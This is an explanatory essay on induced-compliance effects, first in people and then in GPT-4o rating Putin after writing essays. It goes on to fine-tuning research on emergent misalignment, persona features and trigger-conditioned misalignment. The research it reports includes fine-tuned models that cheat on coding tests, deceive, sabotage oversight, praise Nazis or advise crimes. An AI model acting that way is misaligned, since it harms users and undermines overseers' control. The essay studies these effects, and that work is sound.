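Spamann cites a 2010 study by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, which found that practising lawyers often overestimate their chances in their own cases. But real lawyers can choose their clients and may choose those they believe in. Melnikoff and Strohminger avoided that problem by assigning clients at random. According to the *Reporting Summary* for Melnikoff (2020), a survey company found the lawyers through public employment records, so they had not volunteered for a study of bias. The experiments show that legal training does not remove the effect, but they cannot show how much training reduces it, because the lawyers and the public judged different cases.

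The debating tournaments allow a closer comparison, since beginners and veterans argued the same motions. Among debaters with less than the median experience, the two sides' factual beliefs differed by 10.0 points, compared with 4.1 among the rest. The gap was similarly smaller among debaters who had done well at past tournaments. This may be because experienced debaters know more facts, or because people who are easily persuaded by their own arguments give up debating sooner. But experience made no difference to debaters' confidence in their assigned case.

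Knowing about the bias does not seem to protect debaters much either, since the debating community evidently expects people to start believing their own side and its members still do. The adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters, predicted a difference in factual beliefs of 10.5 points online, and the actual difference was 7.8. Their forecast for confidence was almost exactly right.

A more demanding exercise may work better than awareness or a reminder. In a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, people who wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating no longer showed the bias. Lawyers and debaters routinely think about the weaknesses in their cases, but usually to find replies to them.

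## GPT-4o writing essays about Putin

A chatbot will argue either side of most questions when asked. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) used this to run an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They had it write essays for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rate him.

Study 1 consisted of 150 separate conversations on the ChatGPT website. The researchers told GPT-4o that they were collecting essays for a future experiment, some presenting Putin as a good leader and some as a bad one. They said it could "freely choose which type of essay to write", but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. They asked for favourable essays in 50 conversations, unfavourable ones in another 50, and essays on the normal distribution in the remaining 50, which served as the control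 group. Each essay was to be about 600 words long.

The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay, but to give its "true perceptions" from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. After each answer, the researchers went back and replaced the question with the next one, so that no answer could influence another. In pilot runs, GPT-4o's ratings had varied between days and between accounts, so the researchers always ran one conversation of each type together.

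Compared with the control group, GPT-4o rated Putin much more favourably after the favourable essay (*d* = 2.16) and much less favourably after the unfavourable one (*d* = 1.80).

### An order or an offer of choice

Study 2 repeated the procedure with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. In three groups, the researchers offered GPT-4o the same choice as before. In the other three, they told it which essay it must write and added a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They had predicted this would make no difference, because they assumed a machine has no sense of its own freedom.

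The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average of all 900 conversations and higher numbers are more favourable. Each *d* compares an essay about Putin with the control essay under the same wording.

| Essay | Ordered: rating | Ordered: *d* | Offered a choice: rating | Offered a choice: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
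| Against Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

The ratings moved towards the essay's position under both wordings of the prompt. When the prompt offered a choice, the shift relative to the control groups was about a third larger in each direction.

Comparing the two wordings directly makes the effect of choice look much larger for the favourable essays (*d* = 0.98) than for the unfavourable ones (*d* = 0.25). The difference for the unfavourable essays was not quite significant when the researchers used only GPT-4o's numerical ratings. The imbalance arose because offering a choice seems to have raised the ratings slightly whatever the essay was about. Subtracting the control groups removes that rise.

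### One model answering 900 times

These values of *d* are far larger than those in most of the experiments on people, but much of the difference comes from a smaller standard deviation. Among students, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences of opinion between them. All 900 conversations used the same model, so the answers varied mainly because a chatbot picks its words partly at random.

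Suppose an essay raises the average rating by 0.8 points. That shift gives a *d* of 0.5 if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, but a *d* of 2.0 if a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4.

GPT-4o's shifts look less extraordinary in scale points than in values of *d*. According to *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a Harvard article on the study, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after freely writing for him than after freely writing against him, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. If the control ratings lay about halfway between, as they did for the four questions combined, each essay moved these ratings by 0.75 to 1 point on a 7-point scale. The students who argued for higher tuition fees moved 0.53 of a point further than the neutral writers on a 9-point scale. As a proportion of the scale's length, GPT-4o therefore moved roughly two to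 two and a half times as far as the students. The values of *d*, 1.83 and 2.75 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for the students, suggest that it moved six to nine times as far.

Running 900 conversations with GPT-4o is more like asking one person the same questions 900 times, with their memory wiped in between, than like testing 900 students, which would show how students in general tend to respond. The conversations give a precise estimate of how one model responded to six prompts, but they provide little evidence about other models or other ways of wording the same request. The researchers obtained the same result with essays on two other leaders, Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to Putin.

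### The essay stays in the conversation

A simpler explanation is that the essay had an in-context effect. A language model predicts the next words from the preceding text, called its context window. When GPT-4o rated Putin, its context window contained a 600-word essay about his strengths or his failings. Text that praises someone usually continues with more praise. The request to ignore the essay left it in the context window and only added another sentence that could affect the rating.

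This would also explain why both essays moved the ratings a long way, in opposite directions. Unless GPT-4o's usual view of Putin was neutral, one of the essays supported that view, and dissonance theory predicts little change from arguing for one's own side.

Lehr and colleagues accept that an in-context effect could account for Study 1, and for the change in Study 2 when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay. They argue that it cannot explain why the change was larger when GPT-4o was offered a choice, because a favourable essay should have the same influence on later text whether GPT-4o chose to write it or had to.

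But the offer of choice is also in the context window, and it differs from the order in several ways. It includes a reason the researchers need one kind of essay and leaves the decision to the model, while the order gives no reason and is worded more insistently. A demand for praise of Putin may make the model's later answers more guarded, which would reduce the shift even if the model isn't sensitive to whether it had a choice. Researchers could test this with many versions of each prompt, including a polite order that gives a reason and an offer of choice that gives none.

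GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it had a choice, and better essays might have influenced the ratings more. To check this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 score the 600 essays about Putin on the writer's apparent opinion of him, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was and how satisfying readers would find the argument. Controlling for these scores hardly changed the effect of choice.

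That makes it unlikely that the essays were more glowing or better written when GPT-4o was offered a choice. The four ratings could still miss other differences, such as an extra paragraph of caveats in the essays it was ordered to write. A stricter test would place identical essays after both prompts, so that only the prompt differed.

### Essays that GPT-4o did not write

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object to treating the context window as one hypothesis among several, because it is part of how the model works. Any effect of a prompt, including an offer of choice, must operate through it. The open question is why one wording has more influence than another. Small and apparently irrelevant changes in a prompt's format or wording can alter a model's output dramatically, and explaining this doesn't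 require supposing that the model has a self. Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the effect of choice is different.

They also repeated Study 1 three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations, as before, and the user's message supplying it in others. The first repeat used the ChatGPT website. The second used OpenAI's programming interface, which lets researchers send text to the model directly. The third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with labels showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. In all three, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards the essay's position, even when the user had supplied the essay.

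This is good evidence that an essay can shift the ratings without the model arguing for anything, though writing the essay may still add to the effect. People can also change their minds after reading someone else's case, and King and Janis found that improvising one changed them more. Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice either, so their experiments challenge the explanation of Study 1 more directly than that of Study 2. They answer Study 2 with the general point about wording, which is plausible, but they did not test it on these prompts.

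In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had denied that their results indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" their critics' evidence. Data could do that by showing, for example, that GPT-4o's ratings shift more after it writes an essay than after a user supplies the same essay. But a model can distinguish its own words from a user's by the labels in its context window, so this difference would not by itself be evidence of anything like a self.

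In at least one other task, telling a model that a different model wrote the text it sees does matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model given a second chance to answer a question tended to stick to its first answer when it could see that answer. This tendency disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed its answer 33.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent when it saw no earlier answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authorship may therefore affect how firmly a model keeps to an answer, even if an essay can influence a rating without it.

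### Continuing a human pattern

A third reading lies between a humanlike drive for consistency and praise simply carrying over from one passage to the next. In the human writing that language models learn from, people who praise a politician usually go on to rate the politician well, and people who volunteer praise probably mean it more often than people under orders. A model that had learned this pattern would rate Putin higher after a voluntary essay, because the writer of such an essay would be likely to do so.

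Lehr and colleagues think the results most likely reflect "emergent mimicry" of human characteristics, and they do not claim that GPT-4o feels discomfort. But they also argue that sensitivity to choice requires some kind of self, at least as a point of reference, and conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of one.

Daryl Bem's observers give us a reason to doubt that step. They considered Bob's payment when they judged how much he had enjoyed the task, though they had not been paid to praise it themselves. GPT-4o could likewise keep track of what the writer of an essay seems to believe and continue the conversation as that writer. The writer would be a character in the text, and the model would not need an attitude of its own to portray the character's.

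The model may also have learned the pattern from psychology textbooks, which have described induced-compliance experiments for decades. Lehr and colleagues borrowed their offer of choice from that literature. In textbook accounts, people change their attitudes more when they are free to refuse. GPT-4o did the same, but the students in the 39-laboratory replication, the largest sample of real people, did not. This fits the idea that the model was reproducing a description, although the more general pattern of voluntary praise would lead to the same result.

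Who a model is portraying affects how easily its stated views change. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and confirm whether a reply has changed it. Every model in the study judged the replies more persuasive when playing the person who had posted than when acting as an outside observer. It would be useful to run a similar comparison for the Putin essays by asking GPT-4o to predict an unknown essay writer's opinion of Putin. If it gave much the same rating, there would be little reason to describe the original rating as its own attitude.

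### Other models and related tests

The closest test on another model comes from Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who simulated Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. They had Gemma 2, a fairly small Google model, play the participants, and raised the payments to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. Simulated participants in a control condition agreed to say what they had really thought of the task. The table shows average enjoyment of the task on a scale from −5 to +5, over 50 simulations in each condition.

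| | Control | Small payment | Large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male students, 1959 | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 with no theory built in | +0.40 | +1.15 | +1.33 |
| Gemma 2 with steps based on Festinger's theory | +0.22 | +0.92 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 2 with steps based on Bem's theory | −0.46 | +0.94 | −0.02 |

In the plain version, the simulated participants who had agreed to praise the task rated it more highly than the control participants did, but the smaller payment had no greater effect than the larger one. An in-context effect would produce this pattern, since agreeing to call a task enjoyable makes a later favourable rating more likely whatever the pay. The result also counts against the idea that models automatically act out famous experiments, because the original finding that people are more affected by the smaller payment is one of the most famous in psychology. However, Gemma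 2 may be too small to have learned that finding, and the experiment varied payment, not choice.

The versions with a theory built in reproduced the 1959 result only after Matyas and colleagues adjusted them by hand. In early runs, some simulated participants treated the pegs as a form of meditation, and the payment hardly mattered because they were glad to help a stressed experimenter. So the researchers added memories that the task was tedious and that $5 was very little money. The version based on Festinger's theory also had instructions to look for inconsistencies and resolve them. These results show that a model can act out dissonance when its prompts describe the steps, but not that it would do so unprompted.

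Other papers use "dissonance" differently. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) applies it to models that contradict themselves, and *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) applies it to models shown evidence against an answer they have just given. Qi and Lerman tested four models on 12 health statements, attributing the opposing claim to sources ranging from an anonymous internet user to the World Health Organization. None of the models moved much on clearly false statements. On exaggerated or overly absolute statements, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model shifted considerably less than Llama 3.3 and Grok 3. Context therefore affects some answers more than others. How good a leader Putin has been is a matter of judgement, so an essay can probably influence that rating more than it could influence the answer to a question of fact.

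Conversation can also shift a model's stated opinions, without any essay. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, researchers gave models political personas and had them talk to one another. Most models began to drift from their assigned opinions after a few messages, and those with conservative personas drifted much more.

The Putin effect may be smaller in newer models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on a criminal case. Both models rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, but the order affected GPT-5.2 much less. This is only a hint, because judging guilt from evidence is a different task from writing an essay about a politician.

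### Starting a new conversation

Lehr and colleagues' experiments did not change GPT-4o's weights. The researchers had turned off ChatGPT's memory feature and the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models, so each conversation started from the same model, with no trace of any earlier essay. The study shows how an essay affects the rest of its conversation, but it is not direct evidence about the model's default dispositions.

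William Watts could question his essay writers again after six weeks because they kept their memories of the essay. The equivalent test for GPT-4o would be to ask about Putin in a new conversation, without requesting an essay first. The new answer would come from the same weights as before, however far the essay had moved the earlier rating. An essay could have a lasting effect only if a developer used it as training data.

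## Language models fine-tuned on a persona's answers

Suppose a developer turns such essays into several thousand training answers from a university treasurer who wants higher fees. A model fine-tuned on these answers will defend higher fees when a user asks about them. It might also recommend cuts to the library or give more frugal advice about a user's own savings, although no training example mentioned either. Whether it does depends on how training changes the weights.

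### What one training step does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a question *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then calculates the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model assigned it 0.01. Most of the loss therefore comes from the places where the treasurer's answer differs from what the model would have written.

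The gradient, ∇*L*, measures how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. The training program changes all the weights, θ, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ → θ − η∇*L*, where η is a small number called the learning rate. It then repeats this with other examples, usually thousands of times.

No weights are reserved for tuition fees. The model uses largely the same ones to answer questions about fees, savings and libraries, so a step that improves one answer can alter the others. If *A* is the training example and *B* is some other question and answer, a small step changes the loss on *B* by approximately

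$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B$$

Training on *A* also makes answer *B* more likely when the two gradients point in similar directions, but hardly changes *B*'s probability when they are at right angles. A reader cannot tell from the topics alone which will happen, because two questions that look unrelated may rely on the same weights in the same way.

### Insecure code and bad advice

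In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an extreme case, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with code that contained security holes, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model afterwards praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

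Another copy, fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests, showed no such change. This copy is the counterpart of the neutral essay, and its result rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning on code has this effect. A third copy, trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a class, also seemed unaffected. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was clearest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

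Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and tried other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on one set of answers, they gave it 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical.

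Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. A model trained on bad advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obviously wrong ones tended to produce absurd replies, which the researchers did not count.

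These models changed on subjects absent from their training, with no persona in the prompt, so they meet two of the tests for a changed disposition. But answers to questions are not the same as behaviour in a task. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight but gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, so a questionnaire can miss such a change in a model, as it can in a person.

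### Features and vectors for character traits

While a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler components called features, to find what fine-tuning had changed. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on the test questions, and then the ten of those that most influenced misalignment.

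The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text, the huge body of ordinary writing that a model first learns to predict. Wang and colleagues named this the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others were most active on sarcasm.

To test whether these features caused the bad answers, the researchers added them to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering. The model then gave misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Subtracting the features from the activations of misaligned models improved their answers. These results show that the features can control misalignment, but people named the features by reading the text on which each one is active, and another reader might label the "toxic persona" feature "hostile language" instead.

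In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web pages for the kind of text behind these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

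Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler method in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the researcher starts with only a description of a trait, collects responses that express it and responses that don't, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's:

$$v_{\text{trait}}=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

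Adding a persona vector to a model's activations strengthens a trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and a tendency to make things up. The activations shifted along the same vectors whether a prompt asked for the trait or training had instilled it. An in-context effect and a change in the weights can therefore produce similar activations.

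These vectors seem to come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports taking vectors from unfinished versions of the model OLMo and adding them to the finished chatbot. A sycophancy vector taken after only 210 billion tokens of pre-training worked. Vectors for evil were unreliable at first, but every one taken after about 3 trillion tokens had a significant effect.

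### Harmless habits and how far they spread

Evidence on more innocent personas is closer to the original question, because the treasurer is not a villain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes some that the company found by accident. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and during training a scoring system gave higher marks to nerdy answers and, it turned out, to metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

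During training, mentions of these creatures rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it, although only answers with the prompt had earned the reward. OpenAI then strengthened the effect by reusing some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because this commercial model was undergoing many kinds of training at once, the cause is harder to isolate than in an experiment, but the case shows that a persona can affect a model's defaults without being malicious.

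Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly tested whether habits trained under one system prompt spread to others. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question. They fine-tuned two small models on four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They trained each model on each habit under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models, and then tested these under other prompts.

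A habit spread more widely to other prompts when the model's activations under the training prompt were already close to its activations with no special prompt. The correlation between that distance and how confined the habit was to the training prompt was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. For example, a Llama model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 60 per cent of answers with that prompt and 51 per cent with other prompts.

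The researchers also used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it did by default, and then trained it to cheat under that prompt. Without the first stage, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than elsewhere, but adding that stage eliminated the gap. This suggests that what a model learns from the treasurer's answers would spread more to other contexts if a developer trained it with no system prompt than if each example began with a description of the treasurer.

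Traits also differ in how strongly they carry over to new subjects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating character in one subject showed the same trait in others, but the evil trait appeared more weakly than the other two. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in five models. Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the subject of the training examples, while unsafe advice generally spread less completely.

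They also found that the spread follows a rule. If *p*ᵢₙ is the share of answers that show the trait on the training subject, and *p*ₒᵤₜ the share on another subject, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so a developer could reduce the spread only by teaching the trait less well. Changing which layers of the network could learn had a different effect. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could.

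With a made-up α of −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 55 per cent of the time in the first case and 45 per cent in the second. The rule predicts a new model's results less exactly. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each of the five models' results from those of the other four, the rule explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but 67 per cent for unsafe advice.

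The kind of request affects the spread of misalignment more than its subject does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers in one of 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment generally spread more easily from medical advice to financial advice than to medical summaries. The treasurer's influence might therefore appear in advice about savings before it appears in a summary of a report on fees.

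### Misalignment behind a cue

A model can also show a persona in some conversations and not others. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, 25 per cent were misaligned. With the same prompt and only 20 per cent insecure code in the training mixture, 22 per cent were still misaligned.

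Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Only the fish recipes in the training data were harmful, and the model had learned that pattern along with the harmful behaviour.

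Fine-tuning on good examples can greatly reduce the misalignment a model learns from bad ones, though some may remain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code after it had been trained on insecure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. But their test questions contained no reminder of the original training. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples and found that a coding prompt still produced misalignment in 0.41 per cent of answers. Retraining a model afterwards seems to work better than mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones, but either method can look more effective than it is if the test prompts don't resemble the original training data.

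### Choosing among characters

One explanation for why fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to praise Nazis is that the same sort of character might do both. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this idea and credits earlier writers with it. In this account, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write and talk in order to predict novels, forum posts and interviews. Later training picks out one character, a helpful assistant, and refines it. Further examples then act as evidence about who this assistant is.

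A training example in which the assistant slips a security hole into a user's program fits a malicious or careless character better than a competent and honest one. Training on it should make the model's assistant more like characters who would do that, including in the other things it says. The treasurer's answers might suggest a person who puts budgets first, and such a person would probably also be strict about savings.

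Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model initially gives a persona a weight of 0.05 and its default persona the other 0.95. The persona would give the answer in the training example with probability 0.5, and the default would give it with probability 0.01. After one example, the persona's weight is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.01}=\frac{0.025}{0.0345}\approx0.72$$

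A second example of the same kind would raise the persona's weight to about 0.99. The persona can be unlikely at the start because it makes the answer fifty times more probable than the default does. If both personas would give the answer with probability 0.5, the weight stays at 0.05. An ordinary answer about opening hours, for example, would not be evidence of whether the assistant was a treasurer.

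This arithmetic is only an analogy for gradient descent, the repeated small steps described earlier. The training program never lists personas or calculates their probabilities. One step usually changes a model far less than the example suggests, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence also counts only once, whereas a developer can train on the same examples several times and change the weights further each time.

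Marks and colleagues themselves think it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence. They cite work in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to gain a new ability, which reweighting existing characters would not explain. They also describe an odd result with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a dangerous one, the model predicted the outcome that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. The model was predicting the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

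Several pieces of evidence support this, though most are indirect. The features that control misalignment are also active on villains in pre-training text. Some of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. The reward was only a score, which carries much less information than a written answer, so it seems unlikely to have specified a whole new character. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drew on one already present.

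### Explanations without a character

A rival account, which requires no character, is that training may build or strengthen a single general direction that makes many kinds of answer worse. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study by Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) in which a rank-one change to one middle layer was enough to cause broad misalignment. Such a change can push the layer's output along only one direction, though by different amounts for different inputs. Wang and colleagues report that, in related work by Edward Turner and colleagues, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time.

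On this view, a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to be harmful only about medicine, because the narrower behavior also requires it to tell medical questions from others. That would explain why the harmful behavior spreads beyond medicine without reference to what sort of person gives bad medical advice.

A persona feature is also a direction in the activations, so finding a direction does not show which of the two accounts is right. One all-purpose direction should produce much the same mixture of bad behaviour whatever the training examples, while different characters should produce different mixtures. Wang and colleagues found different mixtures. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user with more bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature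 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors.

Askin and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with invented subjects and tasks. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, labelled "aligned" and "misaligned", but the labels had no moral meaning and the language contained no people. Training the model on "misaligned" answers in one subject still made them more common in others, so some spread happens without anything that could reasonably be called a character. However, the spread fell sharply when the task changed, so this effect may not explain why a model trained to write bad code starts praising Nazis.

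A third possibility is that narrow training wears away the safety training that made the model behave well, as the subtitle of Giordani's paper, *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs*, suggests. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary version did. Erosion may contribute, but it had little to remove in that model.

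*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against a shared direction on different grounds. How evil a model's answer is depends strongly on how close the question is to the training examples, as measured by the model's activations. This fits the fishing-trip results well. It is less clear that this counts against persona selection, because a model could learn that one character answers questions about fish and another answers the rest.

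Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle of the network, while training spread unsafe advice most when it changed the earliest layers. If training only strengthened an existing feature, one might expect both effects to be strongest in the same layers. Explanations based on a character or a direction don't yet explain why the choice of layers matters.

### Improvising, reading a script and training

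In King and Janis's study, people who improvised changed their opinions more than people who read a script aloud. The closest distinction in fine-tuning is between on-policy training, which uses text the model has just produced, and off-policy training, which uses text from elsewhere. If the parallel held, on-policy training would change a model more than off-policy training would.

For skills, it appears to do the reverse. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned from supplied answers. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The two objectives are

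$$L_{\text{supplied}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)],\qquad L_{\text{own}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[A(x,y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

where 𝔼 means an average and *A* says how much better or worse an answer scored than the model's other attempts. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but the copies that learned from their own answers kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated tests.

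Shenfeld and colleagues found that how much a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task differed from the original model's. They measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 per cent in a simpler experiment on recognising digits.

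The digit experiment also included answers chosen to be as close as possible to what the network would already have said. Training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depended less on who wrote the answers than on how unusual they were for the model. On-policy training tends to cause less forgetting because a model rarely writes something to which it assigns a very low probability.

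At the extreme, a model that trains on its own answers without any selection or scoring should not change at all, on average:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

When a language model is fine-tuned on its own sampled answers, the updates from different answers cancel out on average because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. A person may become surer of an opinion by stating it, but ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent effect.

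The evidence above concerns skills, but a model could keep its arithmetic while its character changes. The most direct evidence on traits comes from Askin and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers to make a misaligned "teacher", then used it to train a "student" that began as a copy of the original model. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned from the teacher's written answers, after a filter had removed harmful ones. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. In off-policy distillation, the student learned from the teacher's answers and the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. The table shows how often students based on a Llama model gave misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7 per cent for the original model and 83.3 per cent for the teachers.

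| How the student learned | Trained on varied everyday requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Writing its own answers does not protect a model's character. On everyday requests, student models that wrote their own answers picked up more misalignment than those that copied the teacher's. In tests with another model, removing the student's harmful answers before they could affect the weights made no difference.

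But this doesn't show that a model persuades itself either. A misaligned teacher judged every token the student wrote, which is more like improvising a speech while a coach approves or disapproves of each word. The reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* rewarded correct answers, not a particular character. On mathematics problems, writing answers and copying them produced almost the same result.

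Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it matters which model wrote the training answers. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for such answers. Some copies were trained on wrong answers written by GPT-4.1 itself, and others on wrong answers written by a Qwen model. When the same prompt later appeared with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of answers were misaligned in the copies trained on GPT-4.1's answers, compared with 21.6 per cent in those trained on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in a DeepSeek model but made little difference in Qwen. In the DeepSeek and Qwen models, misalignment was higher the less probable the training text was under the model before training, as expected if traits follow the same rule as skills.

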